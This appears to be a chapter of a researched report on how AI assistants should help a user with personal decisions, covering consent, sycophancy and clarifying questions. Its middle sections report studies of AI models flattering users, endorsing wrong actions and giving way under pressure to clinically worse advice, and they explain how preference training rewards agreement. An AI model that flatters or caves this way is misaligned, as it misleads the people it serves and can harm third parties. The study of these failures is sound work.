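The comparison with medicine assumes that Maya's assistant knows something like what a doctor knows. The doctor in *Montgomery* knew the risks, and the dispute was over her decision not to disclose them. Doctors learn such risks from training and from records of many similar patients. No comparable training exists for improving someone's life in general, and nobody can put a figure on the chance that leaving early on Thursdays will keep Maya from getting her promotion. An honest assistant will often have to tell her that it doesn't know. That also weakens the case for deferring to it, since the people in these surveys were willing to leave decisions to someone with expertise they lacked.

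An assistant also can't examine Maya. Before any of Emanuel and Emanuel's four doctors spoke, a surgeon had removed and measured the tumour, and the patient had been scanned for signs that it had spread. Maya's assistant has only her records, which may not show whether anyone requires her to stay late or whether she is ill. But it has more time to talk than a doctor does. Critics of the duty in *Montgomery* complained that consultations are too short to discuss every risk. The assistant can discuss Thursday's meeting whenever Maya has a moment, so lack of time is seldom a good reason not to ask her, although her patience is limited.

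Liability is different too. Mrs Montgomery could sue because her doctor owed her a recognised duty and her baby suffered a physical injury that courts recognise as a loss. Doctors also answer to a professional body, in Britain the General Medical Council. If Maya lost a friendship because an assistant made changes she hadn't asked for, she would struggle to show that anyone owed her a legal duty to protect it, or to say what it was worth. Much of what keeps doctors careful about consent is therefore missing for an assistant, so its limits depend more on how its developer designs it.

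The largest difference is that medical consent usually begins once doctor and patient broadly agree on the problem. Nobody doubted that the woman with breast cancer needed treatment for the cancer. Maya has said only that she feels stuck. Suppose the assistant concludes that her problem is lack of sleep. It could then describe several ways of sleeping more, explain the risks of each, and act only on the one she chose. She would have consented to every step but had no say in the diagnosis, and if the problem was actually her job, she might still be stuck.

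## When help becomes flattery

A wrong diagnosis can also come from Maya herself. Suppose she writes a week later: "I've worked out why I'm stuck. It's my friends. They never make an effort, and then they make me feel guilty about work. Give me a plan for moving on from them." The assistant can see in her calendar that she was the one who cancelled three dinners this month. It has heard nothing from her friends. It could reply:

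> You're right to protect your energy, and it takes real strength to admit that people are holding you back. Here's a four-week plan for stepping away from them.

This reply is flattery, meaning agreement or praise that the evidence does not warrant. Researchers call it sycophancy. The reply isn't paternalistic, because Maya still makes every decision. But she asked for help with her thinking, and the reply only repeated her opinion and added a compliment.

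### Sympathy, encouragement, respect and flattery

Maya's message contains a feeling, an explanation for it and a decision. An assistant can respond warmly to the feeling and the decision without endorsing the explanation.

| Response | What justifies it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | She feels hurt | "It's hard to come home late and feel guilty as well." |
| Encouragement | Evidence that she can do something | "You've kept these friendships going for years, so you can probably manage one awkward conversation." |
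| Respect for her choice | The decision is hers | "Whether you keep seeing them is up to you." |
| Flattery | Nothing the assistant knows | "They're clearly holding you back." |

Even if her friends are treating her badly, agreeing with her would be flattery, because the assistant has heard only one side and would be right only by luck. Flattery can even contradict what a user says while approving of the user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the answer "You did what's right for you".

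Agreement is often correct, so counting how often a model agrees is not enough to measure flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, treat agreement as a fault only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Their seven-step scale runs from strong challenge to explicit validation, with implicit validation just below the top. If an assistant gave Maya only a plan for leaving her friends, with no praise, the response would probably count as implicit validation because it takes her explanation for granted.

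### How training can reward agreement

Preference-based training can produce flattering replies without anyone intending it. Suppose a rater must choose between a reply that agrees with Maya about her friends and one that mentions the cancelled dinners. The rater can't question the friends, and the agreeing reply is more pleasant to read. If raters often prefer the agreeing reply, agreement gets a slightly higher score, and the assistant learns to agree more often.

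Even a weak preference can become a strong habit. In a common form of this training, developers reward high scores but penalise the assistant for drifting from its earlier behaviour, and a number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If two replies differ only in whether they agree, ideal training changes the odds of agreement from $\pi_0$ to $\pi$ as follows:

$$\frac{\pi(\text{agree})}{\pi(\text{disagree})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{agree})}{\pi_0(\text{disagree})} \times e^{(r_{\text{agree}} - r_{\text{disagree}})/\beta}$$

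Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowdworkers' choices between pairs of AI replies. The crowdworkers preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. Excluding ties, they favoured agreement 59% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.355. If $\beta$, the training penalty for departing from the original model, is 0.1, this gap raises the odds of agreement about 35-fold, so an assistant that used to agree half the time would agree 97% of the time.

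That is close to a worst case, because it assumes that the score rewards every kind of agreement. The raters were more selective, and they differed between collections. The figures below show how many percentage points more often raters preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) |
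|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Some of this preference is sensible, since people should prefer a reply that confirms a true claim. But a model could still learn from it to agree with users in general. Maya's claim about her friends fits the second or third row, where Chatbot Arena's voters liked agreement most and the Community Alignment annotators had little preference for it. The study measured these preferences but didn't train models on them, so it doesn't show how much flattery they cause.

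An AI judge can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and her colleagues had a model write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model on criteria that emphasised each of 20 values, and again on criteria that favoured its opposite. Unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% when the criteria emphasised the value and 36.9% when they favoured its opposite. The researchers had picked values likely to increase unwarranted agreement, and values picked at random raised it in some cases and lowered it in others.

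Developers have also released models that their own users found too flattering. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, after a public backlash over its sycophancy.

### How often models side with the user

Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with people on three collections of text. For the first and third, they counted a reply only if it clearly endorsed or rejected what the user had done or planned to do. For the second, they asked each model for a one-word verdict.

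| Collection | People endorsed | Models endorsed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | about 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community judged to be in the wrong | 0%, by selection | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions | no comparison | 47% |

In one of the Reddit posts, the writer had left rubbish hanging from a branch in a park because there were no bins. The top human reply blamed the writer, but GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

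The paper's headline finding is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, but accounts of the study disagree over whether this means per cent or percentage points. The underlying counts in the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), show that it means percentage points. On requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39.1% of clear replies, while the models' rates ranged from 77% to 94%. The average gap is 48 points, so the models endorsed users' actions more than twice as often. The headline 49 appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, although the 47 has no human baseline.

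The advice comparison excluded most replies because they took no clear side. With those replies included, people explicitly endorsed the user in 12% of replies and the models did so in 11% to 40%, with two small models at about the human level. The human replies were mostly top-voted Reddit comments, and Maya's sister might be gentler. Still, these caveats don't easily explain the models' verdicts on the Reddit posts, because in about half of them the models cleared someone whom the community had blamed.

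The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, on models that are now old. The version of GPT-4o they tested predated the withdrawn update and endorsed users in 91% of its clear replies to requests for advice. GPT-5, which OpenAI released after the withdrawal, endorsed users at the same rate. Withdrawing the update removed an extreme case but left a more ordinary tendency to endorse users in place.

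### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In the first two, people imagined being in a dispute where online opinion had gone against them, and read a reply that either took their side or blamed them. The second experiment also varied whether people thought a human or an AI had written the reply. In the third, people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the effect of a flattering reply compared with a critical one, on a scale from 1 to 7.

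| Outcome | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, human or AI label (801) | Real conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willing to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Making amends covered apologising, improving the situation and changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. Neither a warmer style nor the label reliably changed these results. One possible reason for the effect is that the flattering chatbot in the third experiment raised the other person's point of view in fewer than a tenth of its messages.

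People nevertheless preferred the flattering replies. They rated them 9–15% higher for quality and trusted their source more. In the first and third experiments, they were also 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. A developer who trained on those ratings or tracked how often users came back would get more flattery.

The experiments had no neutral condition. The researchers instructed the critical chatbot to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user told it. The experiments therefore compared a chatbot that always sided with people to one that always blamed them, and part of the effect may come from the blame. In the third experiment, the researchers deliberately sought ambiguous conflicts, so some people who left less sure of themselves may have been in the right. The researchers asked about intentions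 straight after the conversation and did not check whether anyone later apologised.

### Flattery in real requests for guidance

Anthropic looked for flattery in about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. It used a classifier to check whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations. The rate was 38% in conversations about spirituality and 25% in those about relationships. People ask about relationships far more often than spirituality, so relationships accounted for the most sycophantic conversations in total.

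Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, against an average of 15% elsewhere. Claude flattered users in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic names pushback as one reason flattery is more common in relationship conversations, but the extra pushback can't explain much of the difference. Six more conversations in a hundred include pushback, and each is nine percentage points more likely to include flattery. That adds about half a point to the flattery rate, which is 16 points higher for relationships than overall. Unless pushback has a much stronger effect in relationship conversations, the larger cause is probably another that Anthropic mentions, which is that Claude hears only one side of a quarrel.

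Anthropic turned the patterns of pushback into invented relationship conversations and trained its next models on them. It then stress-tested a new model by giving it real conversations in which earlier models had flattered the user, presenting the earlier replies as its own, and grading what it wrote next. Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and less often on other subjects too. In one conversation, a user had asked whether some text messages seemed clingy, and an earlier model changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy, but pointed to anxious thoughts the user had described earlier.

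Anthropic makes no claim about how much the new training data contributed, because many things change between one model and the next and it had no version of Opus 4.7 trained without that data. A Claude model also did the grading, and it may have had some of the same blind spots it was checking for.

Newer models can still give way when a user keeps asking. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, had AI-simulated caregivers ask for advice about a child, an ageing parent or an animal. Some asked neutrally, and others wanted an option that clinical guidance ranks as worse. Among cases that a model had answered appropriately when asked neutrally, a caregiver's preference for the worse option raised the share the model got wrong within five rounds by 10 to 51 percentage points, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 went wrong in 7% of cases in its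 first reply, 42% after one follow-up and 70% by the fifth round. Expressing fear or claiming to know the patient best had much less effect unless the caregiver also asked for the worse option.

Maya's friends are in a similar position to those patients, since they would bear some of the harm from her plan and have no say in the conversation. The parallel is loose because the medical cases have a right answer in clinical guidance, while no comparable guidance exists for deciding who let a friendship lapse.

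### Warmth without an answer

A reply can also comfort Maya without giving her anything to act on. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) calls this goal displacement. In the paper's example, someone who has just lost a job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. A displaced reply tells them to take their time and lean on friends, but never mentions unemployment benefits. Raters detect goal displacement by mentally deleting every purely supportive sentence and checking whether the rest still answers the question.

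Across 18 models, the rate of displacement on difficult requests ranged from 0% for five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to 37.7% for Llama 3 8B. Displacement is a separate fault from flattery. The flattering reply to Maya would pass the deletion test because the four-week plan would remain. When two people scored 80 replies for both faults, they found flattery in 28 and displacement in 6, including 3 replies with both.

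Preference-based training seems to reduce displacement. Ariel and Laban compared successive versions of OLMo-2, an open model, on requests that combined distress with a practical obstacle. Displacement stayed at 52.3% after the model learned from example answers and fell to 13.8% after preference-based training. Raters may dislike empty comfort but still enjoy agreement, so a developer could fix displacement while making flattery worse.

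### What a profile changes

Maya's assistant also knows a good deal about her. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before a message written to get a model to agree with that user. Unwarranted agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone other than the user made little difference.

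*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) reports a more mixed result from nine models. It compares replies written with and without a user profile, and measures emotional support separately from agreement. On requests for advice, the reply written with a profile was more emotionally validating in 66% of pairs but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27%. If the profile had no effect, both figures would be 50%. In debates, where the model was more like a peer, the reply written with a profile was more open to the user's opinion in 70% of pairs. Over ten rounds of argument, models gave way more often when rebuttals were based on the user's personal experience, but not when they were only given a profile.

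The two studies are easier to reconcile given what the models received. Kelley and Riedl reduced the requests for advice to a bare question, so nearly everything a model could use to question the user's view came from the profile. Bhattacharjee's team wrote every message to invite agreement. Kelley and Riedl also changed the task along with the role, so they can't say which mattered. Maya starts by asking for advice, but if she answers an objection with "You don't know what it's like to get home at nine to another message like that", the conversation becomes more like the debates.

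### Disagreeing by habit

Training against flattery could produce an assistant that disagrees regardless of the evidence. Some of the measures would not detect this. Anthropic's classifier treats holding a position under challenge as a good sign, but it is a good sign only if the challenge contains no new reason. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recognise that strongly disputing a valid claim is also a mistake, but their main rate doesn't count this mistake, so a model that disputed every claim would get a perfect score.

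Some models already intrude when people want only sympathy. Ariel and Laban included 35 messages of this kind, and Mistral 7B answered 42% of them with problem-solving that nobody had asked for. The most capable models did so in 8% of cases. Independence can also take the form of overconfident diagnosis:

> You say it's your friends, but you're really avoiding them because you're afraid they'll see how unhappy you are.

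This sounds more perceptive than flattery, but nothing in Maya's calendar supports it. She would also find it hard to rebut, because the assistant could treat a denial as further avoidance. Kelley and Riedl's result for advice needs the same caution. They attached personality profiles to questions at random, so a reply that challenged the user's view because of the profile was independent of the user but not necessarily right.

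### When disagreement is warranted

Flattery and habitual disagreement are both faults because the assistant bases its view on what Maya thinks instead of on the evidence. Her opinion does count as some evidence, because she knows her friends and the assistant doesn't. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds between two explanations: her friends are pulling away, or work has left her no time for them. The numbers below are invented.

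| What the assistant learns | Chance of this if friends are pulling away | Chance of this if work is the cause | Resulting probability that friends are pulling away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya blames her friends | 0.8 | 0.5 | 62% |
| She cancelled three dinners | 0.3 | 0.6 | 44% |
| She repeats the complaint, more angrily | 0.7 | 0.7 | 44% |
| Her friends met twice without inviting her | 0.4 | 0.1 | 76% |

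A flattering assistant would move towards her view at the third row, where she has added only force. A habitually contrary one would stay put at the fourth, where she has added a fact. No assistant can estimate these chances precisely, but it can ask the same things of its own disagreement before voicing it:

- **Does her plan depend on the claim?** If Maya only wanted to skip one dinner, the assistant would have no need to argue about whose fault it was.
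- **Can she check the reason?** She can look up the cancelled dinners, but she can't look up a hidden fear.
- **Would the assessment stay the same if she had taken the other side?** If she had blamed herself on the same facts, the assistant should still think that both explanations were possible.
- **What would change it?** If the assistant can't name anything, it isn't responding to evidence.

Maya's request passes all four. Her plan rests on the claim, and acting on it could cost her friendships that she may not get back. A reply could then read:

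> That sounds tiring, especially at the end of a long day. I can't tell whether your friends have stopped trying, but you cancelled all three dinners this month, so work may be part of this. If they've been leaving you out, I'd see it differently. It's your decision, and I'll help you step back from them if that's what you want.

If Maya answers, "I know I cancelled. I still want some distance," she has heard the objection and made a choice. Repeating the objection would be nagging, and calling her choice brave would be flattery. The assistant can help her write to her friends that she needs some time to herself, without making accusations it has no grounds to believe.

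## When to ask and what to ask

The assistant admitted in its reply about Maya's friends that it couldn't tell whether they had stopped trying, but it could have asked her. It also has to choose between asking and guessing when it answers her first message, because it doesn't know what she wants to change. A question takes some of her time and patience, but a wrong guess could be much worse for her.

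### Weighing a question against a guess

Decision theory offers a simple rule. Asking pays when the chance of guessing wrong, multiplied by the loss from a wrong guess, exceeds the cost of the question:

$$p_{\text{wrong}} \times L > c$$

Suppose Maya has authorised the assistant to run her evenings until the end of the month, but hasn't said what she wants from them. Two goals seem equally likely: winning the promotion and getting her free time back. Let the trouble of answering one question count as 1, and a month arranged around the wrong goal count as 14. The expected loss from guessing is 0.5 × 14 = 7, which is more than 1, so the assistant should ask. If the assistant is equally unsure of her goal but is only going to suggest one idea for Thursday, a wrong guess might count as 1.5, for the trouble of reading the idea and rejecting it. The expected loss is then 0.75, which is less than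 1, so the assistant should make the suggestion without asking.

This rule is a special case of what decision theorists call the value of information, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply to AI agents. Let $b$ be the agent's current belief about what the user wants, $b_y$ its belief after hearing answer $y$, and $V$ the expected value of the best action given a belief. A question $q$ is then worth

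$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking, and acts if no question is worth more than its penalty. For Maya's month, $V(b)$ is −7 and $V(b_y)$ is 0 whichever goal she names, so the question is worth 7. A question is worth nothing if every answer would lead to the same plan, even if the answers would reveal a lot about her. In guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

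The most important assumption in the calculation for Maya is that she knows the answer. If she names her real goal with probability $r$, asking still leaves an expected loss of $14(1-r)$, so the question is worth $14r - 7$. At $r = 0.7$ it is worth 2.8, and the assistant should still ask. If she has no idea and picks a goal at random, the question is worth nothing and asking it leaves her 1 worse off.

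The rule also assumes that one of the two goals is right, that the assistant's odds are accurate, and that asking has no other effects. It applies only to questions that seek information. If the assistant were 95% sure of her goal, asking about it would no longer be worthwhile (0.05 × 14 = 0.7), but the assistant would still need her permission to act.

People roughly follow the rule. In one experiment in *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), participants imagined instructions such as a friend's request to fetch a pot from a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask which cabinet. Going from one cabinet to two raised the rating by about 20 points, but a third cabinet made no difference. The risk of a worse mistake, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, raised it by only about 4.5 points.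 People seem to respond more to whether they have any doubt than to how much is at stake.

### How rarely models ask

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* that AI models hardly ask any questions. Their test, VagueBench, starts from real requests to a commercial assistant, each containing everything needed for a good answer. They break each request into goals and details, then remove some of these to make two vaguer versions.

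| Version | Example | Information left, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Summarise this article in five bullet points about its economic implications | 100% |
| Intent-vague | Work on this article, five bullet points, about its economic implications | 77% |
| Fully vague | Work on this article | 19% |

A second language model plays the user and holds the complete request. In one example, the user says only "Palo Alto Japanese food" but wants a restaurant near University Avenue for a business dinner, with a private room, at about $120 a head. The simulated user reveals details only when asked about them, so it gives the budget only if asked about money. It answers irrelevant questions with a reply such as "I haven't decided yet". The conversation ends when the first model answers, when it has recovered the complete request, or after ten turns.

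VagueBench measures three things:

- **Asking rate:** how often the model's first reply is a question. It should ask about vague requests and answer complete ones.
- **Information per turn:** how many hidden goals and details it recovers per turn, counting only the conversations in which it chose to ask.
- **Coverage:** how well the final answer matches the complete request. With precision $P$, which falls when the answer assumes things the user never wanted, and recall $R$, which falls when it leaves out things the user did want, coverage is $2PR/(P+R)$.

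None of the seven models asked a question in response to more than 11% of the vague requests, and larger models did not consistently ask more. Two human judges thought at least 96% of a sample needed a question, but they could see the complete request, which made the gaps easy to spot. The test also counts a reply as an answer if it gives advice and then ends with a question, so these rates may somewhat understate how often the models asked.

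### Rewarding useful questions

Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to ask better questions. A reward for the final answer alone wouldn't show which of several questions had helped. Their method, DialogGRPO, therefore maps out possible conversations before training starts. At each point on the map, a stronger model that can see the hidden information proposes several questions, and the simulated user answers them. A question that uncovers $n$ new pieces of information receives the score

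$$R = Q + \alpha \min(n, n_{\max})$$

The second term rewards what the question uncovers immediately, up to a cap. $Q$ is the average result of sampled conversations that continue from there, measured as final coverage minus a penalty $\lambda$ for each turn. A question that uncovers nothing gets the average $Q$ at that point, minus $\lambda$. The method then computes $A$, the number of standard deviations each score lies above or below the average of the competing questions, and weights each question by $e^{A/\beta}$ in training.

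Here are some invented figures for the restaurant request, with $\alpha = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\beta = 1$:

| Question | New information | $Q$ | Score | Training weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What's the occasion, and what's your budget?" | 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 3.8 |
| "Which part of town?" | 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| "Do you like sushi?" | 0 | – | 0.70 | 0.3 |

The model learns mostly from the first question, which is weighted about eleven times as heavily as the last. The results below compare the trained model with the untrained model and with a version that the researchers only instructed to ask a question when necessary.

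| Model | Asks: intent-vague | Asks: fully vague | Asks: complete | Coverage: intent-vague | Coverage: fully vague | Coverage: complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% | – | 0.60 | 0.52 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% | – | 0.58 | 0.53 | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Qwen, instructed to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
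| Qwen, trained | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The instruction made the model ask more questions, but it asked about complete requests almost as often as vague ones. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that prompted models similarly either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help. After training, Qwen could tell complete requests from vague ones. On fully vague requests, the trained model also recovered 0.87 pieces of information per turn, compared with 0.38 for the instructed version.

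The gains in coverage are harder to credit to the questions. Coverage rose by 0.16 on complete requests, where there was nothing to ask about, so training must also have changed how the model answers. The gain was about the same on intent-vague requests, at 0.15, and was clearly larger only on fully vague requests such as Maya's, at 0.29.

### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

Models can often recognize an ambiguous question when asked to check, but they rarely ask for clarification on their own. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested whether the low asking rates could be due to models not noticing when something is missing. It used 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" with no country or year. When the researchers asked ten older models whether each question was ambiguous, most identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When the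 researchers asked the same questions in the ordinary way, the models nearly always answered, and the model that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

The models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of this apparent recognition was a tendency to answer yes. Even when they judged a question ambiguous, they seldom asked for clarification, and adding relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less often. Maya's records, such as her calendar, are very different from encyclopedia articles but could have a similar effect, since they give the assistant plenty to write about but don't show what she wants.

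The wording of a request also seems to affect how models respond. Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, sorted 16,447 opening requests for advice from public chat collections into six styles, using features such as length, detail and how much people said about their own situation. Two of the styles were vague. One was short, personal requests, and models replied to 12% of these with a clarifying question. The other was long messages that said little about what the person wanted. Models replied to 8% of these with a clarifying question, close to the 7% for a middling style, and to only 19% with a direct answer, so many people who wrote them got neither.

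The pattern held within every topic and at every message length. It also held among the long messages that contained a question mark, so it isn't just a result of people venting without asking for anything. But the study compared different people's messages, which may have differed in other ways, so it can't show that rewording a request would change the reply. Maya's message is short and personal, like the messages that drew the most questions, though even those got a question only about one time in eight. If she had written four paragraphs about her manager, her commute and the new office, ending with "I don't know, I just feel stuck", she might have been less likely to get a question.

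### What a profile leaves out

Litvak and Liu (2026) argue in *The Severance Problem* that memory can hide how much an assistant still doesn't know, even when it seems to reduce the need for questions. The title refers to a television series whose characters, while at work, know nothing about their lives outside. They wrote 30 requests for advice, invented ten people to make them, and noted which personal facts would matter to each request. They then gave five models a short profile of the person, a list of things the models might not know, both, or neither.

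The list covers six areas: the person's body, their time, the consequences they face, their past, their other roles, and their feelings. The assistant fills in each area or marks it unknown. It would fill in some of "time" from Maya's calendar, but it would still mark as unknown whether she is ill, looks after a parent or has tried to change jobs before.

| What the models received | Relevant gaps raised per reply | Replies with invented information | Replies with harmful advice |
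|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.8–2.6 | 0–1% | 5–19% |
| Profile | 1.1–2.2 | 4–12% | 2–13% |
| List of unknowns | 3.5–5.8 | 0–0.3% | 1–10% |
| Both | 2.9–4.2 | 2–4% | 1–9% |

The ranges run from the lowest of the five models to the highest. With only a profile, every model pointed out fewer gaps and made up more. But harmful advice fell, and an AI judge rated the replies more useful. Adding the list to the profile reduced invention and harmful advice in every model, although harmful advice fell by less than a quarter in two of them.

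The drop in harmful advice is better evidence that the list of possible gaps helps than the rise in gaps mentioned, because models given such a list would be expected to mention more gaps. When the models also had a profile, the list made their replies slightly less useful at first because they asked questions before advising. In a follow-up with one model, Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers answered its questions from the full profile and asked for advice again. Usefulness then rose from 3.57 to 3.67 out of 5 with both the list and the profile, but fell from 3.72 to 3.61 with the profile alone.

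### Why life goals are harder

In most of these tests, the vague request has a complete version or a correct answer. VagueBench creates gaps by deleting words, so a good question can always recover what the researchers removed. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains models to ask about requests for images, partly because complete descriptions of images already exist. Huang and colleagues could even count the missing facts because each of their puzzles has a unique answer, but nobody could do that for Maya's life. In logic problems with two facts missing, models underestimated how many were missing about four times as often as they overestimated it.

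Maya may not have decided what she wants. Baek and colleagues found that people who gave fewer specifics also tended to sound less settled about what they wanted. The correlation was modest (0.36) and an AI model judged both from the same messages, but it suggests that people who make vague requests sometimes haven't decided yet. In VagueBench, the answer "I haven't decided yet" counts as a wasted turn. From Maya, it could be the most useful thing she says, because the assistant would know to help her choose a goal rather than keep asking what it is. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that preferences can emerge or change during a conversation, and that their test leaves this out.

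The ask-or-answer rule is also hard to apply if Maya has no settled goal, because there is then no right guess and the chance of guessing wrong has no clear meaning. The rule would undervalue a question that helped her think, since it values a question only for what the assistant learns.

**The wording of a question can shape the answer.** "Do you want the promotion or your evenings back?" implies that Maya can't have both. If she picked one, the assistant would record as her goal a preference it had helped create. An open question leaves her more room, but it is harder to answer in the evening, when she may be tired.

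Questions can also change how people treat the advice that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as buying a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. Half of them first answered two questions, for instance whether they wanted to fit the lock themselves. Two of the three recommendations broke one of the stated requirements, as perhaps with a self-fitted lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

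People who had answered questions felt better understood, spent less time reading (55 seconds on average, compared with 81) and accepted more recommendations unchanged. This was partly reasonable, since the recommendations now matched their preferences. But they also accepted 52% of the faulty ones, compared with 39% in the other group. Nearly all of the increase came from mistakes on subjects they had answered a question about, 60% of which they accepted. Participants didn't have to live with a faulty lock, so people might check more carefully when the decision is real. Still, if the assistant asks Maya which evening suits her friends and then books the night of her client review, she may be less likely to notice the clash because she has just been discussing evenings.

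**Questions can collect too much.** Zhang and colleagues and Litvak and Liu warn that developers could use their methods to gather personal information. DialogGRPO gives credit only for information that the answer needs. This limits questions meaningfully when someone wants a restaurant, but almost anything about Maya could bear on whether her life is going well. Suppose a question about her health would improve the advice by 3 and require 1 in effort from her. Under the rule, the assistant should ask. But if answering would also make her feel exposed, and that harm counted as another 4, asking would leave her worse off. The assistant can't know this in advance, so it should explain why it is asking and let her decline without giving a reason. It should also hesitate to ask about her friends' private lives, because they haven't agreed to tell it anything.

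These difficulties affect which question to ask as well as whether to ask one.

| Question | Can she answer it? | What could it change? | What does she have to disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What would make your life better?" | Perhaps not, since she has just asked the assistant | Nearly everything | Only what she chooses |
| "Does anyone require you to stay late?" | Yes | Whether leaving earlier is an option | A little about her job |
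| "What was different the last time you felt less stuck?" | Probably, from memory | Which problem to start with | Only what she chooses |
| "Are you having problems at home?" | Yes | Possibly a great deal | Something private, perhaps about someone else |

The first question is the most obvious, but it leaves her to work out the problem herself. The second suits a conversation that is already about work. The third is a better way to begin, because it asks about something that happened and doesn't assume what the trouble is.

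### Asking first or suggesting first

The assistant could open with that third question:

> I'd like to help. When did you last feel less stuck, and what was different then? If nothing comes to mind, I can suggest somewhere to start.

Or it could offer a provisional suggestion that states its assumptions:

> I don't know yet what's making you feel stuck. You've been working late four evenings a week and you cancelled three dinners this month, so I'm guessing you'd like some time back without giving up on the promotion. If so, you could keep this Friday free and see whether it helps. If I've guessed wrong, what have I missed? I haven't changed anything in your calendar.

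The second reply gives Maya something to react to, which may be easier than describing what she wants from scratch. It also relies on her being able to correct the assistant. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes such corrections in the calculation. When simulated users could correct an answer with little effort, the system often calculated that asking first had no benefit. This matches the earlier case of the idea for Thursday, where the penalty for a wrong guess was 1.5.

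The figure of 1.5 assumes that Maya notices a wrong guess. Suppose the suggestion concerned her whole month, and that with probability $s$ she missed the mistaken assumption and followed the plan anyway, losing 14. The expected loss would be

$$0.5 \times \big(1.5(1-s) + 14s\big) = 0.75 + 6.25s$$

This exceeds the burden of a question once $s$ passes 0.04, so asking first would be better if she missed a wrong assumption more than one time in 25. A tired person could easily miss one that often if it were in the middle of a long plan. A free Friday is a safer suggestion because she would lose much less if she followed it by mistake.

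Stating assumptions doesn't make them right, either. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, research agents that stated an assumption and carried on usually lost more quality than agents that showed no sign of noticing a gap. The gaps they noticed may just have been larger, so this doesn't show that stating assumptions did harm. But the reader had to get through a full report before finding out that it answered the wrong question, whereas Maya can reject a suggestion about Friday in a few seconds.

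VagueBench would count the provisional reply as a failure to ask, so training only for a high score on it would push the assistant towards the first reply. The provisional reply seems better for Maya's opening message, provided that it stays short and the step is easy to undo. A free Friday could also help her find out what she wants, which she may not be able to say in advance. If she then asks the assistant to plan the rest of her month, a wrong guess would matter more, so the assistant should ask what she wants the time for before it moves anything.

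## Whether people who follow the advice are better off

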